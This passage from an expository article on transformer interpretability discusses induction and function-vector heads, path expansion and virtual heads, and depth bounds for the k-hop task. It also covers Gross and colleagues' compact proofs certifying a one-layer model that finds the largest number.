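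In every row, the result for all three inputs is close to the product of the separate results. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36, and the measured figure was 0.35. Small omissions in different parts of an explanation therefore seem to compound. If the same held for a chain of ten parts, each recovering 97 per cent, the whole would recover about 74 per cent. This suggests that getting each part nearly right may not be enough in a deep model. However, six results from one small model can't establish that recovery multiplies in this way, and the percentages aren't true fractions, since they can fall below zero or exceed 100.

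### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls from earlier to later tokens in a text. Many researchers instead use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples and the model completes a new one. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, the new country's capital doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies can't supply it.

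Function vectors are another possible mechanism. Averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task gives a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that supply these vectors with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then inserted a head's average output from correct prompts and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer.

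The two groups were mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the top induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads whenever they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

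With this precaution, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it considerably, and the gap between the effects of ablating the two kinds of heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had about the same effect.

The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token. In models of 345 million parameters or more, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one name, in-context learning, for two different abilities. The evidence now suggests that heads that only do induction don't play a leading role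 in few-shot learning in large models.

It is less clear whether matching and copying also play a part in function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt, as a precaution, did not ablate heads that do both. They considered this possibility and noted that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still did serious damage, which is hard to explain if the two functions have to work together.

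*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in the language model GPT-J, the heads with the largest effect attended mainly to the answers in the worked examples, much as induction heads would. But several heads with this pattern did not show induction attention on repeated random tokens, the standard test for induction heads. The test can therefore miss heads that do something similar on meaningful text.

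*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that induction comes in more than one form. It distinguishes token-level heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy each word as a unit. Token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense, while concept-level heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

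The division may not be clean in every model. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that helped with translation between English, French and German. The head also had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens, but a copying score of only 0.20.

### Several circuits, formed in phases

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in seven models of the Pythia family. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head moved in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They didn't remove induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop, so this remains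 a guess. It also doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed a small problem that a model can't solve by copying. A two-layer attention-only transformer with an MLP classifier at the end received four example item-label pairs and then had to label an item that wasn't among them. Each of three tasks assigned labels to the items differently, so the model had to infer the task from the examples and recall the item's label in that task.

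Accuracy rose in three steps:

- At 30 to 40 per cent, the model used only the new item and ignored the examples.
- At about 75 per cent, it also used the labels in the examples, but not which items they belonged to.
- At 100 per cent, the first layer joined each item to its label, as a previous-token head would, and the second layer gathered these pairs to identify the task.

The model can sometimes use the labels alone to rule out a wrong answer. Suppose there are two tasks, no two items share a label within a task, and no item has the same label in both tasks. The model then has two candidate labels for the new item. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the other candidate must be right.

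With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, although the circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth learning curve therefore does not show that a model learned only one mechanism or learned it gradually.

The Markov-chain models of Gibson and colleagues, described earlier, also adapt to their context in more than one way. A model can predict from the statistics of the current sequence, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. In the more advanced version of the second strategy, the first layer attends strongly to the previous state, but the second layer spreads its attention widely instead of attending to matches. A previous-token head can therefore be part of a circuit that has no induction head.

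### What an induction head says about a deep model

Finding an induction head in a deep model shows that one of its heads continues repeated random tokens as expected, and that earlier components contribute, since an ordinary head can't do this alone. It doesn't show how much the model relies on the head or what else the head does on ordinary text. One induction head in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model also sorted lines of text into categories. When a line paired a month with a fruit, for example, the head attended mostly to earlier lines that did the same, even with different words. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on lines of the right category.

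The test also doesn't show how the head gets its information. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use position vectors and Q-composition instead of a previous-token head. When Gibson and colleagues traced the induction circuit in their two-layer model, they found that its queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP.

In deeper models, the record of the preceding token can reach a head by many more paths. A clear example of literal copying in Olsson and colleagues' largest model is a head in layer 21 of 40. About 800 attention heads and 20 or so MLP layers come before it. The record could reach it directly from any of those heads, or through a chain of several components.

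## What more layers add: the number of paths and the tasks that use them

If the attention patterns are held fixed, one can count the paths through an attention-only model exactly. Elhage and colleagues write the model as a product with one factor for each layer and multiply it out, a step they call path expansion. This gives few enough terms to study for a two-layer model, but trillions for a twelve-layer one.

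### Multiplying out the layers

Each layer passes the residual stream on and adds the output of each of its H heads. A path therefore has 1 + H options at each layer, since it can go through one of the heads or skip the layer. Let P_h = W_O W_V be the OV matrix of head h, and A^h its recorded attention pattern. In a two-layer model, the logits at position i are the sum of three kinds of terms:

- the direct path, W_U W_E t_i
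- for each head h in either layer, Σ_j A^h_ij W_U P_h W_E t_j
- for each first-layer head g and second-layer head h, Σ_j (A^h A^g)_ij W_U P_h P_g W_E t_j

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, which is 13². A model with L layers of H heads has (1 + H)^L terms. For twelve layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, this is 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13. For 96 layers of 96 heads, as in GPT-3, the number of terms has 191 digits, even without counting routes through MLPs.

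The exponential growth in the number of paths comes from the long ones, where a path's length is the number of heads on it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of single heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of two-head combinations with its square, and the number of three-head combinations with its cube. The twelve-layer model has 144 paths of length one, 9,504 of length two and 380,160 of length three, but about three quarters of all its paths go through a head in at least eleven of the twelve layers. If an analyst could show that paths longer than three don't matter, fewer than 400,000 would be left.

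A path through two or more heads is a virtual attention head, which behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the heads' patterns (A^h A^g for two heads), and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices (P_h P_g). For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. If each puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, the virtual head puts 0.81 on the token two back, 0.18 on the previous token and 0.01 on the current one.

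Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may do the work of such a head. They also speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models. A full head can move 64 numbers or more from each position, so using one for a small job, such as finding out whether a text is in the past tense, is wasteful.

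A virtual head is poorly suited to induction, however. In the text A B C A, a second-layer head can't retrieve B by attending from the last A to the first, because the causal mask prevents a first-layer head at the first A from reading the token to its right. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) derives this from the product of the two heads' attention patterns. If the last A reaches B through an intermediate position, that position must be at B or after it. The model therefore has to store the first A at B's position, whether or not A appears again, and then use that record to decide where to attend.

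### The terms in an attention score

The list of terms for the logits takes the attention patterns as given. Explaining how the model computes those patterns requires expanding the attention scores. The score of a head in layer l combines the stream at the current position with the stream at the attended position. If the earlier patterns are held fixed, each stream is a sum of (1 + H)^(l−1) terms, one for every path through the l − 1 layers below. The score pairs every query-side term with every key-side term, so it has (1 + H)^(2(l−1)) terms.

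The earlier table for the induction head had four rows because it covered only one first-layer head, which gives (1 + 1)² = 4 terms. With 12 heads per layer, the score of a second-layer head has 169 terms. The score of a head in layer 12 has about 3.2 × 10^24, because the query and key sides each have more than a trillion paths. Even that count treats the attention patterns in layers 1 to 11 as known, although each is the softmax of scores that have expansions of their own.

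K-composition, and with it the induction circuit, appears only in these scores. In the expansion of the logits, the induction head in A B C A is a path of length one, which copies B from position 2 to position 4. The previous-token head isn't on that path, so freezing the attention patterns and then deleting that head's contribution to the logits would hardly change the prediction. Someone who ran this test might conclude that the head does nothing useful.

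Gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another, can miss it too. Elhage and colleagues note that once an induction head attends confidently to one position, its softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key hardly changes the attention pattern. The derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A). For the weight of 0.98 in the earlier example, this is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a weight of one half. Gradients therefore increasingly understate the importance of the record the circuit depends on as the head attends more confidently to the right position.

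### Removing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues had seen no significant V-composition in their two-layer model, but 144 virtual heads that are negligible one by one could still matter together. To check, they needed to remove all of them at once. A virtual head has no output of its own that one could set to zero, because it exists only in the multiplied-out formula, and running the model in that form would be very slow and exponentially slower with each added layer. They found a way around this:

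1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with these patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The loss is now that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved in the previous run. The stream now holds the direct path and all paths of length one.
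4. Repeat. Each further run lets in paths that are one head longer.

This works because the heads in step 2 read only embeddings, so their saved outputs contain only paths of length one. In step 3 the heads also read those outputs, so their own saved outputs contain paths of length one and two. The fall in loss from one run to the next is the joint effect of all paths of the added length. A twelve-layer model needs 13 runs to separate every length, although it has 2.3 × 10^13 paths.

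In the two-layer model, the virtual heads had only a small joint effect. The terms for single heads mattered much more, and when Elhage and colleagues divided these by layer, the second layer's had the larger effect. The bug later found in their composition plot doesn't affect this result. But the result covers only V-composition, because all the runs reuse attention patterns that the intact model computed. The effect attributed to the second-layer heads therefore includes the previous-token head's influence on where they attend.

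The method needs little compute because it measures the paths of a given length together, so it can't show which of them are responsible for an effect. A small joint effect also doesn't show that each path is unimportant, because helpful and harmful paths of the same length can offset each other.

### Why running the model is cheap and listing its paths is not

After each layer, a transformer adds everything into one vector per position, and the next layer processes that sum once, however many paths have gone into it. At each position, the twelve-layer model computes 144 head outputs without tracking which part of the stream came by which route. Similarly, a product of twelve factors, (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) and so on, takes eleven multiplications to evaluate once each bracket is added up, though it has 4,096 terms when multiplied out.

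An explanation could proceed in the same way, one layer at a time, but it would then have to describe what the residual stream contains. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be unusually hard. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, and together they have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They therefore preferred to multiply out the weights that link one component to another and study those links separately, which gives readable terms but a large number of them.

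The terms can also be misleading when read individually. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a forum post on the practice of crediting each component with its direct effect on the logits, describes "clean-up behaviour", in which one component writes a vector to the residual stream, others use it, and a later component erases it by writing its negative. Suppose the vector would raise some token's logit by 5 if it were not erased. The expansion then contains a direct path from the first component to the output that contributes +5, and a path through the erasing component that contributes −5. Both terms are correct, but together they have no effect on the prediction. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this behaviour, including heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices.

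Elhage and colleagues warn that normalisation also makes it hard to compare paths that go through different sets of layers, because each layer rescales what it reads by a factor that depends on the input. Once a model has MLPs, the contributions of its paths no longer simply sum. A commenter on *The residual expansion*, another forum post that splits a network into paths, objected to treating the paths as an ensemble of independent parts, since removing one can change what an overlapping path computes.

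The number of paths is only an upper limit on the number that matter. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that attention scores in GPT-2 usually break down into a few significant terms when the vectors are written in the right coordinates. For a task where the model has to pick the right one of two names, the paper uses this to graph which heads influence the attention scores of later heads. The links in the graph generally had a causal effect on whether GPT-2 picked the right name. This is encouraging for analysis, but one task in one model doesn't show how often scores are this simple. A proof would also have to bound all the terms that the analyst ignores as small.

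### Chains of lookups

Plain induction gives no reason to expect long paths. Xu and colleagues trained models with about 20 million parameters on random text in which each token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model had great difficulty with the task, a two-layer model learned it perfectly, and a four-layer model learned it no faster than the two-layer one.

A task that needs more layers has to contain steps that depend on one another. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, built one by repeating the induction step. In the k-hop induction heads task, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this from there until it has done so k times. The answer is the token it reaches, or a special symbol if any lookup fails.

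In the text D E C D B C A B A, with positions numbered from 1 to 9, the last token is A. The earlier A is at position 7, so the first hop leads to the B at position 8. The earlier B is at position 5, so the second hop leads to the C at position 6. The third hop leads to the D at position 4, and the fourth leads to the E at position 2, which is the four-hop answer.

A model could spend one layer on each hop, after a first layer that records each token's predecessor. That would take k + 1 layers. Pointer doubling is much faster, and it works because all positions compute at the same time. Position 9 needs to know where its first hop leads, but positions 8, 6 and 4 can find out where their own first hops lead in the same layer. In the next layer, each position looks up the place it points to and copies the pointer it finds there. This doubles the length of every jump:

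| Pointers after | Position 4 (D) | Position 6 (C) | Position 8 (B) | Position 9 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 (one hop) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Layer 3 (two hops) | none | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Layer 4 (four hops) | none | none | none | 2 |

In layer 4, position 9 already stores a pointer to position 6, two hops away, and position 6 stores a pointer to position 2, two hops further on. A single attention step combines them into a four-hop pointer from position 9 to position 2. If each head copies the token along with the pointer, E moves from position 2 to position 4 in layer 2, to position 6 in layer 3 and to position 9 in layer 4.

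That route is a virtual head made of three heads, so here a long path does carry the answer. Holding the attention patterns fixed would reveal the route but not why the head in layer 4 attends from position 9 to position 6. It does so only because layers 2 and 3 computed that pointer, and this dependence acts through the attention scores.

Doubling also keeps the number of paths small. With one head per layer, a model with L layers has 2^L paths. A model that makes 16 hops one at a time needs 17 layers and has 131,072 paths, while one that doubles its jumps needs 6 layers and has 64. With doubling, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, k, so the number of paths grows in proportion to k. Someone analysing a trained model with six layers of 12 heads wouldn't know in advance which heads to ignore, and would have about 4.8 million paths to consider.

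### How many layers the chain needs

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can solve the k-hop task at every position of a text of length N, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It needs only one head per layer and a constant width if the vocabulary has no more than N tokens. For k = 1 the formula gives two layers, as in the induction circuit. As in their one-layer theorem, the model may apply any function at each position, and its numerical precision in bits is proportional to log N.

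Their evidence that fewer layers are not enough is conditional on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is about massively parallel computation. In this model of distributed computing, many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, work in rounds and exchange messages between rounds. According to the conjecture, no protocol in this model can distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes in fewer rounds than some constant times log N.

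Sanford and colleagues connect this to transformers by showing that a protocol can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. One machine for each token computes its queries, keys and values, one machine for each pair of tokens computes their attention score, and other machines pass the results between them. A transformer that solved k-hop in too few layers would therefore yield a protocol faster than the conjecture allows.

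The bound applies when k is even and grows like a fixed power of N, with an exponent of at most 1/2. If the width times the number of heads is at most of order k^(1−ε), for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. The limit on width is necessary for the same reason as in the one-layer theorem.

Other results in the paper don't need the conjecture. A recurrent network, which processes the text from left to right and carries a fixed-size state forward, needs either at least k layers or a width of order N/k⁶. A one-layer transformer that generates intermediate tokens before answering needs at least k of them, unless the product of its number of heads, width and precision is of order N/k⁶. For small k and long texts, both therefore have to take the hops more or less one at a time. The deep transformer has an advantage because every position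 can work on its own part of the chain at the same time.

Training can find the fast solution, at least when a model has only this task to learn. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters on 100-token texts with a four-token alphabet. Each model had to handle every k from 0 to 16, given in the input. Four-layer models did well up to k = 4, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, so each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain a model could follow. Deeper models also generalised better when training data were limited.

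The attention patterns of these models corresponded closely to the intermediate pointers, such as where the first or second hop leads. This is better evidence for doubling than accuracy alone, because a model could reach the same accuracy by another method. But the models were trained only on this task, and Sanford and colleagues had no theory of how training finds the solution. The experiment shows that gradient training can build long chains of composition, but not how often such chains help a model predict ordinary text.

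### Longer matches without more layers

An induction head can also become more sophisticated by matching more than one preceding token. In the text A B C D B E A B, the token B has been followed once by C and once by E, so matching B alone gives each a probability of one half. Matching the pair A B leaves only C. A head that matches the last k tokens is called a k-th order induction head, and the next-token frequencies it would find are called the conditional k-gram model.

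In a Markov chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the previous k symbols. When the probabilities are unknown, these frequencies are a natural way to predict it. A reasonable guess would be that higher orders need more layers, as more hops do.

Longer matches don't require more layers, though they can require more heads and a wider model. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) first gives a construction with two attention layers and k heads in the first. Each of these heads can fetch one of the preceding symbols, and a second-layer head then compares all k at once. For an alphabet of S symbols, the width is (k + 2)S + k + 1, which is 109 for ten symbols and order 8.

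Depth can also replace the extra heads. If each position holds the last two symbols after one layer, a second-layer head that looks two positions back can extend that to four, and a third layer can extend it to eight. *Transformers on Markov Data* proves that a depth proportional to log k is enough, then improves this to three layers with one head each, whatever the order of the chain. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers with one head each, the same as for ordinary induction.

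The last k symbols always sit at the same distances from the current position, so a model can gather them all at once. In the k-hop task, by contrast, it can't know where the third lookup should start until it has the result of the second. The length of the chain of dependent steps is therefore a better guide to the depth a prediction needs than the amount of context the prediction uses. These results are about what a model can do with some choice of weights. A trained model with twelve layers may still spread a simple match over many of them.

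Using fewer layers and heads can also make a model's behavior harder to prove. A single head can encode k symbols and their order in its output by using attention weights that halve with each step back. With k = 20, the oldest symbol then has a weight of about one millionth. Two contexts that differ only in that symbol produce almost the same vector, and the next layer must distinguish them. Such a model has few paths to list, but a proof that it always finds the right match would need error bounds smaller than that millionth.

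## Certifying a one-layer model that finds the largest number

Before trying to prove anything about an induction head, we would want to know whether a proof about a transformer can take less compute than running it on every input. Gross and colleagues tested this on nearly the simplest useful transformer, which outputs the largest of a few numbers. It has a single layer with a single head, so no head depends on another. Their best compromise between compute and the tightness of the bound took about four million times less compute than running every input, and proved a lower bound on accuracy less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. Most of that saving in compute required very little understanding of the model.

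### The task and how the model solves it

The input is a sequence of K numbers between 0 and 63, each with its own token, and the correct output is the largest number. Most of the work uses K = 4. The model has no MLP and no normalisation, its residual stream has 32 dimensions, and it adds a learned position vector to each embedding. Only the logits at the last position count, so the query always comes from the last number in the sequence. Each of the study's 151 models started from a different random seed and trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs.

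The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention scores hardly depend on the last number, and they rise by an average of 1.24 for each increase of one in the attended number. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a 41 as to a 40. If the sequence contains a 50 and three 47s, the 50 gets 93 per cent of the attention. With three 49s instead, the 50 gets only 53 per cent, so near-ties are the hardest inputs.

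The OV circuit copies numbers above about 6 well, meaning that attending to one of them raises its own logit more than any other. Failures on smaller numbers matter little, because the largest of four random numbers is below 7 in only about one input in 7,000. The terms that depend on position and the direct path from the last number to the output are small.

### Measuring the length of a proof

The certificates described earlier combine a computation C on the weights with a general proof (the lemma) that C returns a valid lower bound. When C checks every input, the lemma is true by definition. A C that uses less compute skips most of the inputs, so its lemma has to show that the skipped ones can't bring the average below the number C returns.

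The full proof also includes a record of running C on a particular set of weights. The lemma is the same for every model and is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. Checking the proof takes the same number of operations, so a compact proof takes little computation to check.

A proof's length doesn't include the work of finding it. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that he leaves out the time spent studying the network and the search that produced any complicated string of data in the proof. This suits both uses of the proofs. Someone who relies on a guarantee only has to check it, and someone grading an explanation wants to know how much work it saves, however hard it was to find. The drawback is that a short proof may exist for a large model but be hopelessly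 hard to find, and its length wouldn't reflect that difficulty.

Measuring proof length also identifies explanations that don't simplify the network, which experimental tests can miss. Gross told Filan that causal scrubbing would give a perfect score to an explanation that consists of the whole network, but this explanation leads to a proof as long as the exhaustive check. The statement "it computes the largest number" is very short, but it doesn't refer to the weights, so proving that a given model fits it still takes work.

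One can always shorten a proof of the model's accuracy without understanding the model, by accepting a proportionally lower bound. For example, running the model on half of all inputs, chosen from those it gets right, and counting the rest as wrong proves an accuracy of at least 50 per cent with half the computation of checking every input. Understanding the model is useful if it gives a better bound for the same amount of computation.

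The one gap in the certificates is that the lemmas are about real numbers, while computers round every result. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding errors, but leave this to future work.

### From 16.8 million inputs to 87,000 cases

For four numbers, the exhaustive check takes about 2^47 operations. To find a check that takes fewer, Gross first set a limit, such as an operation count that grows no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, and then looked for the way of splitting the inputs into cases that captured the most within that limit.

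The cubic proof uses only one fact about the mechanism, which is that the model succeeds by attending to a single token. Everything else counts as error. For each wrong answer, let v_t be how much attending to token t favours that answer over the right one, and let a_t be the attention score of t. Leaving positions aside, the head's total push towards the wrong answer is

s = Σ v_t e^{a_t} / Σ e^{a_t}

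where both sums run over the tokens in the sequence. The model is right if s, together with the small contributions from elsewhere, is negative for every wrong answer.

Since s is a weighted average, it can't exceed the largest v_t. But a proof that used only this fact would have to allow for a head that ignores the largest number, so the accuracy it guaranteed would be zero. Gross and colleagues instead replace tokens in the sequence, which keeps the attention realistic. If two positions hold different tokens x and y, they compare the sequence with one that has x in both positions and one that has y in both. The numerator and denominator of s for the mixed sequence are each halfway between those for the other two sequences, so its s lies between theirs. At least one of those two sequences is therefore at least as bad as the mixed one.

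For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, the argument keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20, and replaces the other two with either two 12s or two 31s. If the model is right on both 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20, it must also be right on the original. Repeating this step reduces any longer sequence to ones with at most three different tokens. Gross and colleagues call these pure sequences, and they call the property that allows the reduction convexity.

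If the head prefers some positions, the mixed sequence still lies between the two purer ones, but no longer exactly halfway. The certificate has to cover every order of the tokens, so it assumes the least favourable one. It separately accounts for what the head copies from the position vectors, as if all the attention went to the worst position.

That leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. C checks each combination with every possible number of copies of the third number, then counts the sequences that these checks cover. For example, suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the model passes with two copies of any number from 0 to 45 but fails with 46 to 49. With that largest and last number, 7,500 sequences have numbers below 50 in two of the remaining positions. The certificate covers the 3 × 46² = 6,348 of them that use only numbers up to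 45 in those positions and counts the rest as wrong, although the model may get many of them right.

The cubic proof takes about 2^25 operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.31 per cent. The saving over an exhaustive check grows quickly with the length of the input, because each added number multiplies the cases in an exhaustive check by 64. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models with other input lengths and, in one group, a vocabulary of 128. For sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers from the original vocabulary, the same proof gave average bounds of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent, in under two minutes. An exhaustive check for 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, which the paper estimates is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Gross's comparison with the training of GPT-4, mentioned earlier, is therefore far too low.

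### Using the rest of the mechanism

A cubic-time proof is feasible with a vocabulary of 64 tokens but not with the 50,000 of a typical language model, where there are about 10^14 combinations of three. A faster proof can't loop over combinations of three tokens, and it must use more information about what determines where the head attends.

The table of attention scores is nearly rank one, meaning that each row is almost a multiple of the same row. A singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of rank-one tables and gives the strength of each. For the attention scores, the first rank-one table is about 620 times as strong as the second. It gives every query nearly the same factor and each key a factor that grows with its number, so the weights make the model attend more to larger numbers.

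For each combination of largest and last number, the sub-cubic proofs fix a gap g. They cover a sequence only if every other number either equals the largest or is at least g smaller. The gap guarantees the largest number a minimum share of the attention. The proofs then assume that the rest goes to whichever smaller number does the most harm when copied. The number that draws the most attention and the number that does the most harm may be different, so this worst case may not match any real input. But finding the two separately requires looping over only two tokens at a time. The search for good gaps can be slow, which doesn't matter because it is part of finding the proof.

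Taking worst cases separately can give a very loose bound. Suppose one quantity is 5 for token A and −5 for token B, and another is −5 for A and 5 for B. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. To tighten the bound, Gross and colleagues take the average of the part of one quantity that varies little, add it to the other quantity, and bound only the small remainder separately. This "mean+diff trick" raised the bound of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

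They tried 102 strategies: the exhaustive check, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives averages over the 151 models with K = 4. Their average true accuracy is 99.92 per cent. In the table, v is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the stream.

| Proof | Growth of the cost | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | v^(K+1) K d | 2^47 | 99.92% |
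| Cubic | v³K² | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | v²K² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | v²K² + v²d | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cost of attention scores reduced to vd | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% |

Using the first fact about the mechanism, that a single token matters, cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of four million and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using nearly everything else that Gross and colleagues learned about the model cuts the computation only about 16-fold further and lowers the certified accuracy by another 25 points. This second reduction would be greater for larger vocabularies, since it replaces a term cubic in vocabulary size with a quadratic one. Still, it is encouraging that one can avoid exponential growth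 with input length while understanding so little of the model, though the small benefit from a detailed explanation is discouraging.

Gross and colleagues think the poor bounds reflect gaps in their understanding. For instance, they had no efficient way to bound the OV table, so they had to multiply it out in every proof, which adds the v²d term. They suggest that they lacked a more efficient method because they don't know how the matrices copy 64 tokens through only 32 dimensions.

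There is some support for this reading. If a bound is poor because the table of attention scores isn't exactly rank one, models closer to rank one should get better bounds from proofs of the same length. They did, but in the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio of the first two singular values explained only 41 per cent of the variation between models. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds, because they compress the computation more, and an imperfect explanation loses more when it replaces more of the model.

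### Structureless noise

As far as Gross recalled, the model works at least as well if one replaces the table of attention scores with its rank-one part. The remainder looks almost random but is not zero, so a proof has to show that it can't change the answer. Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless noise.

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices: the embedding, the query weights, the key weights, and the embedding again. Each matrix has its own noise. One way to measure the effect of the combined noise is to multiply the noise matrices together and compute the maximum row difference, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. Only differences within a row affect attention.

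A proof whose cost is only proportional to the number of weights can't afford the multiplication. Gross and colleagues therefore derived a cheaper bound for the product of two matrices A and B. For row r of the product, it is

max over i, j of ((AB)_ri − (AB)_rj) ≤ Σ_k |A_rk| · max over i, j of (B_ki − B_kj)

One can compute the last factor once for each row of B and reuse it for all rows of A. But taking absolute values discards the signs. If a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 0), the two contributions cancel and the product is (0, 0). The true row difference is 0, but the bound is 6. With 32 contributions of equal size and random signs, the sum would typically be about six times the size of a single contribution, but the bound has to allow for 32 times that size.

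The slides from the Topos Institute talk show what this does to a product of four noise matrices:

| Way of bounding the product | Bound on the maximum row difference |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | about 1.8 |
| Twice the largest absolute entry | about 2.0 |
| Row-difference bound after multiplying out part of the product | about 5.7 |
| Row-difference bound applied recursively, one matrix at a time | about 97 |

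The recursive bound is about 54 times the true value. If these are scores before the usual division by √d, which is the more favourable reading, noise of 1.8 would be about a quarter of the difference in score between two neighbouring numbers. Noise of 97 could cancel a number's lead over one that is 14 smaller, and a proof that had to allow for this would certify few inputs. The two calculations describe the same model and differ only in how much multiplication went into the bound.

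When Gross and colleagues applied rank-one approximations to each constituent matrix in this way, they could prove nothing useful about the model's accuracy. Proofs that approximated the multiplied-out table as a whole did much better, though the results depended on how the remainder was bounded. The version in the table above, which uses row differences, gave an accuracy bound of 67.5 per cent, while bounding the remainder from the singular value decomposition alone gave 28.4 per cent.

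In a one-layer model, an analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices together. This doesn't work when a non-linear step lies between the matrices, as it does wherever one layer feeds another. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, the difficulty is not only that analysts have missed a clever method.

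Some noise is also useful elsewhere. For example, removing one of a model's nearly perpendicular vectors would stop it from interfering with the others, but would also remove the information it carries. Proving how close to perpendicular the vectors are generally requires comparing every pair. Gross told Filan that a faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the vectors were chosen systematically instead of at random.

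### Adding a non-linear layer

The model that finds the largest number has no MLP, but Gross described to Filan two follow-up projects on networks that have one. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, extends the approach to group operations, a broad class that includes combining rotations or rearrangements.

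The simplified addition network adds the embeddings of the two numbers, applies a ReLU and reads off the answer. The embeddings place each number on circles, so that adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. Treating the neurons as a black box would require running every pair of numbers through them. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral around a circle. Each neuron supplies one of the thin boxes whose areas add up to approximately the area under a curve.

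This shortens the proof because an integral over a full circle doesn't depend on where it starts. Changing the inputs or the candidate answer amounts to rotating the circle, so one calculation covers every case. The rest of the proof mainly involves showing that the integral is positive and bounding how far the finite sum of boxes differs from it. Gross said that the computation needed for this part falls to roughly the number of parameters plus the number of inputs, instead of their product.

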